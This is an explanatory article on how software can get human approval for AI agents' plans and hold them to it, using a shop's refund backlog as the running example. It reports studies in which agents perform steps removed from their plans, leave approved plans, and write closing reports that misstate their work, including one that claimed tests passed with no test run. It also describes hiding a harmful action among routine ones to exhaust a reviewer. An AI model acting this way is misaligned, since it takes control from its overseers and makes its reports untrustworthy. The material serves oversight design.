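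To test Plover, the first author helped the agent with 26 tasks it had failed to complete alone. The agent then completed 17 fully and six partly. Venkatesan and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because an expert made the corrections. Some tasks may also have succeeded simply because the agent got another try. The researchers didn't test whether the side-by-side view helps people notice unwanted changes.

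For the shop, the comparison might look like this:

> You asked for store credit instead of refunds.
>
> Step 3 was "Refund 31 customers $60 each". Now: "Give 28 customers $60 each in store credit".
>
> New step: "Ask the 3 customers without an account to open one".
>
> Step 4 was "Email the 31 customers about their refunds". Now: "Email the 28 customers about their store credit". (Show changes to the email)
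>
> Step 5 was "Report $1,860 in refunds". Now: "Report $1,680 in store credit".
>
> Step 6 was "Archive the 31 paid requests". Now: "Archive all 40 requests". This reverses your earlier edit.
>
> Steps 1 and 2 are the same.
>
> (Approve the new plan) (Edit it) (Keep the old plan)

Most of these changes follow from the request, but the one in step 6 doesn't, and it would hide the nine unanswered requests again. "Archive all 40 requests" would be easy to miss in a new list of seven steps.

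Ordinary code should make this comparison, using the tool calls and their order. If a model wrote the comparison, it could leave out a change it had made by mistake. The code can also record the user's edits and flag any that a rewrite reverses.

Another safeguard is to let users state rules that every version of the plan must obey. In *U-Define* (2026), a planning tool, users can mark a requirement as a hard constraint. After each round of feedback, the model writes a new plan, and the software checks it against these constraints and shows any violations. If the owner had made "archive only paid requests" a hard constraint, the software would have flagged step 6 even if the owner had never edited it.

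An earlier approval should not carry over to a rewritten plan. If the owner approved card refunds and then asked for store credit, the agent should wait for a new approval, even if the owner requested every change. If the owner asks for several revisions before approving one, the software should compare the latest plan with the last version the owner approved, or with the original if there isn't one. Comparing it only with the previous draft would hide an unwanted change the model made two drafts ago.

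## Making the agent keep to the approved list

Once the owner has approved the final version of the plan, the agent still has to follow it. Software can arrange this in three ways. Suppose the shop's owner has removed the message to the finance channel:

- The software only puts the list into the model's instructions, so the model may still post the total.
- A program runs the steps in order and gives them to the model one at a time. No step now asks for a finance message, but the model could still post one while it works on the emails, or refund a customer who isn't on the list.
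- The software also compares each tool call with the approved actions, targets and values. A message to the finance channel matches nothing on the list, so the software blocks it.

Few makers say which arrangement their product uses. Approving a plan can also reduce the checks that follow. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions, approving a plan turns on bypass mode. The agent then works without asking about individual actions, even if the user went through the list line by line.

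*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) suggests recording how enforceable each approval was. In some systems the software can pause the agent before an action takes effect, while in others it only receives evidence afterwards. A checklist could show which case applies next to the approve button. An owner who knows that nothing will stop an unapproved refund might prefer to approve refunds one at a time.

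### When the plan is only text

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tested three mid-sized models on four sets of tasks. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in a ReAct loop with the plan in its instructions. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run passed if every step the program could check had a matching action, in the planned order, even if the agent took extra actions in between.

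The table shows the share of runs that passed:

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

On the first three sets, most runs failed with every model. Results were better on WebArena, though the rates in the study's discussion differ from those in its table.

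Models kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 73.3% of its shortest plans, 31.2% of those with six or seven steps, and 5.9% of those with more than ten. The shop's plan has six steps, and models kept to between 4.1% and 64.1% of plans with six or seven steps, depending on the model and the tasks.

These figures are rough. A run counted as a failure if it missed one step, and the models had written the plans themselves, without a user who cared about every line. The matching was also unreliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the matching program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two people who judged 100 of the household runs, but the two people scored only 0.35 against each other. If people can't agree on whether an agent followed a plan written in words, enforcing one in software will be hard, which is another reason to store each step as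 a structured call.

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone edits an agent's plan, using 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. In some versions the researchers removed a step, and in one they moved the fix ahead of the test.

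Agents still performed steps that had been removed from their plans. Devstral-small also kept writing the test first when the new order put the fix first. Liu and colleagues think models fall back on routines they learned in training. An agent trained on thousands of office tasks might likewise post to the finance channel after a payment, even if that step had been removed. The edited plans only left steps out, though, and an explicit instruction such as "Don't post to the finance channel" might work better.

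Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs, but only one of them followed the plan noticeably better. Both studies used models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably follow instructions more closely. Even with those models, the owner couldn't tell from the checklist whether the agent had departed from it in a particular run.

### What the agent says it did

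Many users learn what an agent did from its closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared those messages with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The software records every tool call in these logs without the model's help.

In the 2,646 sessions where the researchers could recover both a plan and a log, agents abandoned 27.7% of the plan on average. That figure depends heavily on how they counted. They sorted planned and actual actions into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and measured the share of planned types that never occurred. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another would therefore count as keeping to its plan, as would a shop agent that refunded the wrong 31 customers.

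There is also an error in the other direction, because the model that extracted the plans from the agents' messages included items the agents hadn't stated. A hand check found 33 of these among 171 extracted items. So "about a quarter" is a fair summary for broad types of action, but it gives little information about exact steps.

The closing messages mentioned 9.4% of the actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and listing them all would make the summary too long. More seriously, the further a run departed from its plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead of what the agent did. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log contained no test run.

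A checklist that ticks off a step whenever the model reports it finished could therefore show six ticks for a plan that the agent only partly carried out. The ticks should come from the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have a matching action and which actions had no place in the plan. In the shop, a half-finished run might look like this:

> Step 3. Refund 31 customers: 19 confirmed, 2 pending, 10 not started.
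>
> Step 4. Email the customers: not started.
>
> Not on your list: read the shop's returns policy.

The log has to include the tool's response as well as the call. Stripe can accept a refund request while the refund itself is still pending, so the checklist needs different marks for "sent" and "done".

### Running the steps in order

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* also tested executors, which are programs that control the order of the work. With DeepSeek-V4, the best executor raised the success rate from 48.0% to 91.8% on the household chores and from 36.0% to 44.2% on the software bugs.

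Most of that gain would not carry over to an approved checklist. The best executor for the chores made several plans, ran each one and kept the best result, which isn't an option when each run refunds 31 people. For the bugs, the best one had a coordinator split the work into smaller goals for other agents. The executor closest to a checklist wrote a full list in advance and followed it without changes:

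| Tasks, with DeepSeek-V4 | Plan as text | Fixed list, run in order | Best executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% |

Across all three models, the fixed list beat the plan as text in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in one and lost in two, both on WebArena. Several of the differences are small, but the results suggest that holding an agent to a fixed list usually does little harm to its performance, and that the larger gains come from letting it adapt or try again.

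An agent following a fixed list can also stop halfway. On the household chores, the agents had a limited number of actions, and they finished every step of the fixed list in only 54.0% to 72.9% of tasks, depending on the model. If the shop's agent ran out of budget after step 3, it would have issued 31 refunds and sent no emails. The software should therefore check that the agent has enough budget for the whole plan before it issues the first refund.

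Enforcing the order of the steps also doesn't control their values. A program can start step 3 at the right moment and still let the model refund $600 instead of $60.

### Binding an approval to exact actions

To catch a wrong amount, the software has to tie the approval to exact values. Many agent frameworks don't do this reliably. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) were able to measure this in eight frameworks. In four of them, what ran could differ from what the user had approved. They take European payment rules as a model. Under those rules, the code a person enters to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

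*Agenra* (2026) describes a simple way to do the same for tool calls. Each approval creates a permit for one operation with its exact values, and a protected call runs only if an unused permit matches it. The software could create 31 permits from the one approved step, so the shop's owner wouldn't have to click 31 times. If the model then tried to refund a thirty-second customer, or the same customer twice, the call would be blocked because no unused permit would match it.

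Running a call with exactly the approved values can still be a mistake if the situation has changed since approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the complete call while it waits for approval and later resumes with the same values, so nobody can change the amount of a refund in the meantime. But if the customer gets the money back some other way during the wait, the saved call will pay them again.

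EffectMatch, a system by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, deals with both problems. In their main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid in a company's database. It works like this:

1. Fix the approved content. The company's application states the change it accepts: invoice 4711 goes from "pending" to "paid", and the other data stays as it is. The agent doesn't write this statement, because it would then be setting the standard for its own work.
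2. Tie the approval to current conditions. The approval records who gave it, which versions of the data and the plan it applies to, and when it expires. If the company blocks the vendor after approving the payment, the approval no longer holds, even though the invoice and the call are the same.
3. Use the approval once. The software marks it as spent before the action starts. After a crash it stays spent, so restarting the agent can't repeat the payment.
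4. Compare the result. The database makes the change provisionally, and the software lists everything that changed. In the example, a hidden database rule also adds a notification that nobody approved. The call reports success, but the software finds the extra change and cancels both.
5. Save the verdict. Later steps run only if the saved record shows a match.

With $A$ for the approved changes and $E$ for the changes the software observed, the comparison in step 4 is:

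$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{match} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E = A \\ \text{mismatch} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E \neq A \\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } E \text{ may be incomplete} \end{cases}$$

A missing change counts as a mismatch, just like an extra one. If the owner approved 31 refunds and the agent made only 30, the emails would wait.

### How well EffectMatch worked

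Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 12 tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They worked out the correct result of each task beforehand, then ran it normally and with four kinds of fault: a missing change, a repeated change, an altered value and a change to an extra field.

EffectMatch accepted all 36 normal runs and rejected all 117 runs that ended in a wrong result. Without it, the software saved all 117. A simpler safeguard, which discarded the work whenever a tool reported an error, also let all 117 through, because the faults caused no error messages. EffectMatch also accepted another 27 runs in which a repeated call did no harm. It checks the result, so an agent can take a slightly different route to the approved outcome.

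When the researchers switched off the comparison of results, all 117 wrong results came back. Without the rule that an approval works only once, a repeated request took effect again in all 20 trials. With live agents on six tasks, EffectMatch at first saved 51 of 54 correct results. The other three succeeded in reruns, after the researchers fixed how the system finished a run. In a local timing test, the checks typically added about one millisecond per task.

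These are good results for a narrow test. The researchers chose the faults, and someone had to specify the right outcome before each run. In a larger test on 206 tasks, EffectMatch again let no wrong results through, but the approved outcomes in that test came from earlier correct runs, which a shop wouldn't have for a task it still needed the agent to do.

Refunds are also harder to protect than database changes, because the shop can't make a Stripe refund provisionally, inspect it and cancel it if something looks wrong. For outside services that it can control tightly enough, EffectMatch builds the request from the approved content, so the agent can't add or change a field, and then reads back the result. If the result is wrong, EffectMatch can stop the later steps, but the money has already left. If the payment system's reply gets lost, EffectMatch gives the verdict "unknown" and doesn't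 automatically resend the refund.

The shop's software should send one refund and confirm it before sending the other 30. That way, a wrong currency or a missing amount would affect only one customer.

### Three disputed orders

Suppose the owner approves the full plan in the morning, and three of the 31 customers then dispute their payments with their banks. If the banks return the money and the shop also refunds it, those customers get paid twice. The agent should now make only 28 refunds, for $1,680 instead of $1,860. Does the morning's approval cover this shorter list?

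Under EffectMatch's rules, the run would stop until the owner approved a new total, because the data has changed since the approval and 28 refunds don't match 31.

In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), an approval lapses only if something the decision relied on has changed. In the paper's example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 and approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The amount was part of the decision, so the approval lapses and the claim goes to a senior reviewer. An unrelated event would have left the approval in force. If the estimate later dropped back to $4,800, the old approval would stay cancelled.

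In the shop's case, this rule cancels three refunds because the owner relied on those orders being undisputed. Whether it cancels the other 28 depends on what the owner approved. If the owner approved one batch worth $1,860, the batch has changed and the approval no longer applies. If the owner approved 31 separate refunds, the other 28 are still exactly as approved.

The second reading makes more sense here. Each of the 28 customers gets the amount the owner agreed to, and no customer gets anything new. Stopping the run would delay 28 people's money to ask the owner a question with an obvious answer. The owner should still hear about the change:

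> 3 of the 31 orders are now in dispute, so the shop won't refund them. The other 28 refunds will go ahead, $1,680 in all. The emails, the finance message and the archiving now cover the same 28. The 3 disputed requests stay open.
>
> (Show the 3 orders) (Stop the run)

The last two sentences of the notice matter most, because step 6 would hide the three disputes if it still archived all 31 requests. Ordinary code can make all of these changes because the later steps take their customers from step 3.

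EffectMatch's strictness is still useful, because a bug could also make three refunds go missing, and the owner would want to know. So the software should first remove the three disputed orders from the approved set and record the reason. It should then require the refunds to match the remaining 28 orders exactly, and stop the run if only 27 go through.

The check for disputes has to come immediately before each refund, since a customer might file a dispute while the agent is working through the list. Even then, a dispute could arrive in the short time between the check and the refund taking effect. In one of Bhadane and colleagues' test cases, the facts changed after the software had sent a valid action but before it took effect, and the only remedy was to compensate for the action afterwards.

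### Do fixed plans fail when the world changes?

The agent can handle the surprise of the disputed orders easily because it only has to do less. In other cases, an agent may fail by sticking to its plan when a better approach is available. Liu and colleagues found bugs that a model fixed only when it had no plan to follow. Under the standard plan, the model first wrote a faulty test, then repeatedly patched and tested the code without success. Without the plan, it skipped that test and fixed the bug. They conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between how far an agent strayed from its plan and whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

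This is a fair objection to enforcing every line of every plan, but both findings come from coding, where an agent can usually undo a change and a developer can inspect the code before using it. For payments and messages, the agent should change the plan only where the owner has agreed to let it.

A plan can give the agent room to adapt by including likely surprises. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes plans with branches. For instance, an airline agent cancels a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, and otherwise refuses. Before the run, a program checks that the plan can't break the airline's rules or get stuck. During the run, the program checks every tool call against the same rules.

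On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's agents broke none of the rules the researchers had written down. They also completed more tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the airline's rules only as text, it obeyed them in 82% of tasks and completed 52% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 88%, at about two and a half times the cost. When a check blocked an agent, the agent could look in the plan for another permitted route instead of getting stuck.

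Soteria enforces a company's policy rather than a user's approval. By default, its agents may depart from the plan as long as they break no rule, though a strict mode makes them follow it. People also spent a few hours on each set of tasks checking and correcting the formal rules. Branches would still suit a checklist well. The shop's step 3 could include the line "If a customer has disputed the payment, skip the refund and leave the request open." An owner who approved that line would have approved the 28 refunds in advance. People stop reading such lines when a plan has more than a few, so the lines should cover surprises that are likely or expensive.

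The owner can also approve a limit instead of an exact value. Kodathala and colleagues describe permissions that let chosen fields vary within a bound, for a set number of uses and until a set time. The shop's version might read "Refund each of these 31 customers up to $60, once, before midnight." This would help when amounts vary slightly, such as for returns with different shipping costs. A limit gives less protection than an exact value, because the software would accept a refund of 60 cents.

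### Which departures can pass

A workable rule is to let the agent depart from the list without asking in two cases:

- It only reads, from systems that the plan already uses, and sends no data anywhere new.
- It drops whole items from an approved step, for a reason the software can check, and every remaining step still has what it needs.

Everything else needs a new approval, including a new recipient, a different amount, another kind of action, or an order that breaks an order link. For actions that change something, the first requirement is that the agent's new set of actions, $A'$, contains nothing outside the approved set:

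$$A' \subseteq A$$

The second requirement is that each action in $A'$ still meets its preconditions. Here is how the rule handles some cases from the shop:

| What happens | Under the rule | Is that sensible? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks each order for disputes again | Goes ahead | Yes, this prevents double payments |
| Three disputed orders drop out | Goes ahead and tells the owner | Yes |
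| One customer turns out to be owed $75 | Asks | Yes, more money would leave the account |
| The agent wants to refund $50 instead of $60 | Asks | Yes, the customer would still be owed $10 |
| A card refund fails, and the agent wants to use a bank transfer | Asks | Yes, the money would go somewhere new |
| A backup covers 3,800 of 4,000 orders before the agent deletes them all | Asks | Yes, the deletion needs a complete backup |
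| Disputes remove 29 of the 31 refunds | Goes ahead and tells the owner | No, something is probably wrong |

The rule counts whole items because an owner who approves one payment hasn't approved a smaller one, such as the $50 refund, even if the smaller one looks safer.

The backup shows why the second requirement is necessary. Copying 3,800 orders instead of 4,000 is a smaller action by volume, but it leaves 200 orders with no copy. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar case. An agent investigating a failed software release is allowed to select an unreviewed version, direct live traffic and record a review, but it is not allowed to direct live traffic to an unreviewed version. If the agent skips the review, it does less than planned and each remaining action is allowed individually, but together those actions break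 the rule.

As it stands, the rule would let the agent continue after dropping 29 of the 31 approved refunds because of disputes. Each dropped refund has a valid reason, but the owner would want to know why almost all of them were dropped before the agent goes any further. The dispute data might be wrong, or someone might be using stolen cards. The rule needs a limit, such as stopping when a step loses more than a fifth of its items. With that limit, the agent would continue after losing three of the 31 refunds but stop after losing 29. The software should measure losses against the list the owner approved, or an agent could drop a few items at a time and never reach the limit.

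### How much to recheck

The rule works only if the software tracks which facts each approval relies on. Bhadane and colleagues warn that if the software misses one, it will keep using an approval that should have lapsed. Cancelling the approval after any change would avoid this, but it would also cancel approvals that are still valid. In five test cases full of irrelevant events, that method needlessly cancelled all five approvals, while the selective method cancelled none.

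They also replayed 42 scripted cases with and without rechecking approvals. Of 23 actions that the software should have stopped, 15 took effect without rechecking and one took effect with it. Rechecking also made more work for people, who had to review 14 of 43 proposed actions instead of five. In one harmless case, the software held an action after its amount changed, even though the new amount was within the same limit. An approval with a bound on the amount would have let it through.

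The researchers wrote both the cases and the rules, and deliberately compared their system with one that couldn't recheck. The results therefore show that the method works as intended, but they don't measure how many bad payments it would prevent in a real company. Some unnecessary questions are acceptable for a step that moves money, but probably not for one that only drafts text.

### Asking again during a run

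A departure that needs approval doesn't always have to stop the rest of the work. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a system in which the agent can carry on with other tasks while one action waits. The shop's agent could make 30 refunds while the owner decides about the customer who is owed $75. That customer's email would also have to wait, as would the finance message, because its total wouldn't be final yet.

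If the surprise calls for replanning, the software should hold any new steps until the owner approves them. The request should make clear what has already happened, because the owner is no longer choosing between two complete plans. Suppose one card refund fails after the other 30 have gone through:

> 30 refunds are complete, $1,800 in all. You can't cancel them by changing this plan.
>
> The refund for order 1042 failed because the customer's card account is closed.
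>
> New step: "Send $60 to this customer by bank transfer". This needs the customer's bank details, which the agent would ask for by email.
>
> The 30 other emails can go out now. The rest of the plan is the same.
>
> (Approve the new step) (Leave this request open) (Stop the run)

The new approval covers the email and the transfer for order 1042. It doesn't let the agent pay anyone else by bank transfer, even if another card refund turns out to have failed for the same reason. If the owner expects more closed accounts, the request could include an option to extend the approval to all 31 customers, with the same $60 limit for each.

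## How often to ask for approval

Each time an agent asks for approval, the user has a chance to catch a mistake, but answering takes time. A request is of little use if it comes before anyone knows the relevant facts or after the agent has spent the money.

### From one prompt to 144

Suppose the shop's owner wants to approve the plan before the agent opens any of the refund requests. Step 3 can then be no more specific than "Refund $60 to each customer whose request passes the check", because nobody knows yet which requests will pass, or that 31 will.

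If every tool call needs approval, the owner gets 40 prompts for reading, 40 for checking, 31 for refunds and 31 for emails. The finance message and the archiving add one each if the agent can archive everything in a single call. That makes 144 prompts, which would take about 80 minutes at the speed people managed with the consent ledger.

| When the software asks | Prompts | What the owner knows when deciding |
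|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | 1 | The steps and the $60 amount, but no names or total |
| Before the run, and again before step 3 | 2 | At the second prompt, the 31 names and the $1,860 total |
| Before every tool call | 144 | The exact values of one call |
| According to rules set in advance | Depends on the rules | When setting the rules, only the kind of action |

If the owner approves only once, the agent's check in effect determines who gets paid. The software can hold each refund to $60, but it can't compare the names with an approved list because the owner never saw one. A checkpoint before step 3 fixes this by showing the owner the 31 names before any money leaves the account. The software can then tie the approval to those 31 refunds.

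The early prompt is still useful because the user can find out that the agent has misunderstood the job before it wastes much work. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start, as well as asking about individual actions later.

### Checking finished steps during a run

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked how to time checks to save the user time. They first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In most of the tasks, people checked the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this. But one of them said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself".

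People dealt with mistakes in much the same way across tasks:

1. Confirmation: they compared the result with what they had expected.
2. Diagnosis: if it looked wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. Correction: they told the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: they waited while the agent repeated the work from that step onward.

One common mistake was that the agent's description did not match its action. For example, it reported choosing July 4 as a start date, but the screenshot showed July 9.

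The researchers turned this pattern into a model that decides where to place the checks. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. The expected time from there to the end of the task is:

$$T[i,j] = t^{\,j}_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}} \min_k T[j,k] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m \left( \sum_{k=i+1}^{m} t^{\,k}_{\text{diagnose}} + t^{\,m}_{\text{correct}} + \sum_{k=m}^{j} t^{\,k}_{\text{redo}} + \min_k T[m-1,k] \right)$$

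Here $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct, and $P_m$ is the probability that the first mistake is in step $m$. If $p_k$ is the chance that the agent gets step $k$ right, then:

$$P_{\text{ok}} = \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} p_k, \qquad P_m = (1-p_m)\prod_{k=i+1}^{m-1} p_k$$

The $t$ terms are the times for each part of the pattern, and $\min_k$ means choosing the best position for the next check. If the first check comes after step 5 and the first mistake is in step 3, the user inspects steps 1 to 3 and explains the fix. The agent redoes steps 3 to 5, and the model then calculates the position of the next check from step 2, the last step known to be correct. Since the user always checks the final result, a program can work backward from the end to find the best positions for the checks.

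The model schedules more approval checks when the agent is less reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right, and only a final check when the agent got 99% right. It placed more checks around a group of error-prone steps, and fewer when each check took longer.

### What the 48-person experiment found

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checks with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did every task both ways, with different content each time. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and planted its mistakes, so the timing of the checks was the main difference.

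The extra checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. People spent more time confirming in total but saved more time on diagnosing and redoing work. Each check was 38% quicker because people had to think only about the latest steps. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the extra checks, and seven preferred one check at the end.

The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they made the task 4.5% slower.

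The agent in this experiment made a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, and the model was based on the assumption that the agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task. At those rates, it would finish a task without a mistake only about a third of the time. The best agents of late 2026 are more reliable on tasks like these, so the time savings would probably be smaller with them. The experiment also didn't include plan approval or a prompt before every action.

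A more important limit for the shop is that people confirmed steps after the agent had finished them, and the agent could always redo those steps. In the shop, a check after step 3 would catch a wrong refund only after the customer had received the money.

The model can still help if a designer enters a very high penalty for redoing step 3. It would then place a check right after step 2, because a mistake in that step would otherwise carry over to the refunds. But a check on finished steps can't prevent a mistake in the refund itself, such as a wrong amount. To prevent that, the owner has to see the exact values before the agent makes the call. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work.

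### Rules that put off the decision

The owner could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance, such as one that always lets the agent read requests and one that never lets it delete them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether such rules protect people.

The final sample had 113 people from the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and other errands. It proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

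- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had help from a model, which allowed eight actions automatically and passed on the other ten, including all seven that went too far.
- 35 people set four rules before the day began, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell under none of these headings and ran automatically.

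| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setup | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed most of the necessary actions in all three groups.

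The rules did little because most of them only required the agent to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Users in this group approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, and another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so 148 ran in total.

It isn't clear why this group approved so much. People with a "never" rule didn't see the prompts it covered, so the people who did see them may have been more willing to approve. But this can't explain the whole result, because the 39.6% in the table already counts everything the "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had set a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this. People reported feeling in control under all three arrangements, so feeling in control is little evidence of how well an arrangement protects them.

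Another weakness is that the study simulated a single day, with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended, but without them the gap between that group and the group that approved every action was similar, at 25.0 points.

The four headings were broad, too. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for, so "ask" was a sensible choice. Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on what the user keeps approving, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones.

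For the shop, "Ask before any payment" would produce 31 prompts without establishing which refunds are acceptable. A more useful rule would be "Refund up to $60 if the order record shows a return, and never refund an order twice". Ordinary code can apply this rule without asking the owner, who can reuse it for the next backlog. But writing such a rule takes some experience with refunds, so an owner who has never watched the agent clear a backlog might do better to start with a checkpoint.

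### A model of limited attention

If each prompt were free, asking more often could only help. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. A guard program gives every action a risk score. It lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to a person, whose reliability after $\ell$ reviews is:

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

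A reviewer with capacity $C$ catches every dangerous action in the first $C$ reviews. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

Under this model, sending more actions to the reviewer is safer only up to a point. If the guard sends too few, it lets dangerous actions run by itself. If it sends too many, the tired reviewer approves them. Turan calculated the best share for 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge:

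| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

None of these results comes from an experiment on people. The only human input is Turan's own judgment of which of the 125 actions were dangerous. The three reviewers whose agreement about risk was measured were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict person, and they agreed only moderately. Turan simulated the fatigue and acknowledges that the main result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve.

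The model still helps explain why the order of the prompts matters. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to its lowest point, 20%, at the 65th review. If the shop's software asked about every call, the first 80 prompts would cover reading and checking. The owner would give full attention to calls that couldn't lose any money, then review all 31 refunds at 20% reliability. If the software asked only about the refunds, reliability would still be 88% at the last one.

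Attackers could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the harmful action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% stopped it every time after 50, but began to fail after about 100. Strangers write the shop's refund requests, so someone could try this by sending dozens of ordinary requests before a harmful one.

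The formula counts prompts but doesn't account for their size. Reading 31 names on one screen takes more attention than approving a single refund, so replacing 144 prompts with two doesn't reduce the work by a factor of 72. The formula also leaves out breaks. Real values for the capacity and the decline would have to come from studies of approval fatigue in people.

A company can limit the load without knowing the exact curve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping how many reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate cap for each level of risk. If the agents request more reviews than that, the company should slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

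### Preventing mistakes or catching them

A user can also watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer, which differed in how the user delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Forty-eight people took part, using live websites.

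The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to than whether they corrected those actions once visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did much less to improve people's chances of stopping a problematic action when one appeared. No strategy was best on every measure of people's experience.

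This supports reviewing a plan first, but it is also a reason not to rely on the user to catch what the plan misses. Chen and colleagues found that whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment needed their judgment. Unlike a stop button that is always on the screen, a checkpoint points out such a moment, provided it looks different from the routine prompts before it.

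People also seem to dislike supervising agents. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. It sorted the posts into six groups by what mattered to the writer, such as dependability or cost. In five of the groups, the agent had usually met the needs of people who wrote about what it delivered, but in all six it had mostly failed to meet the needs of people who wrote about supervising it. A language model labeled the posts, and Reddit posters may not be typical users. Even so, if a design requires constant supervision, many users will probably stop supervising.

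### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint has to come early enough to change the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that if an action becomes irreversible when software goes live, a checkpoint after that can only document what happened. Zhu and Cai call this "notification rather than control". IMDA, Singapore's agency for digital technology, similarly advises organizations to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

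Reversibility alone would produce too many checkpoints, though, because nobody can unsend an email either. A reasonable rule is to place a checkpoint before a step only if all of these are true:

- The user couldn't fully undo the step by the time they noticed a mistake.
- A mistake would do enough harm to justify the interruption.
- Something the user needs for the decision becomes known only during the run.

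If everything important about a step is known beforehand, the user can decide on it while approving the checklist, and a second prompt adds little. If the step is small or easy to undo, the agent can do it without asking and then report what it did.

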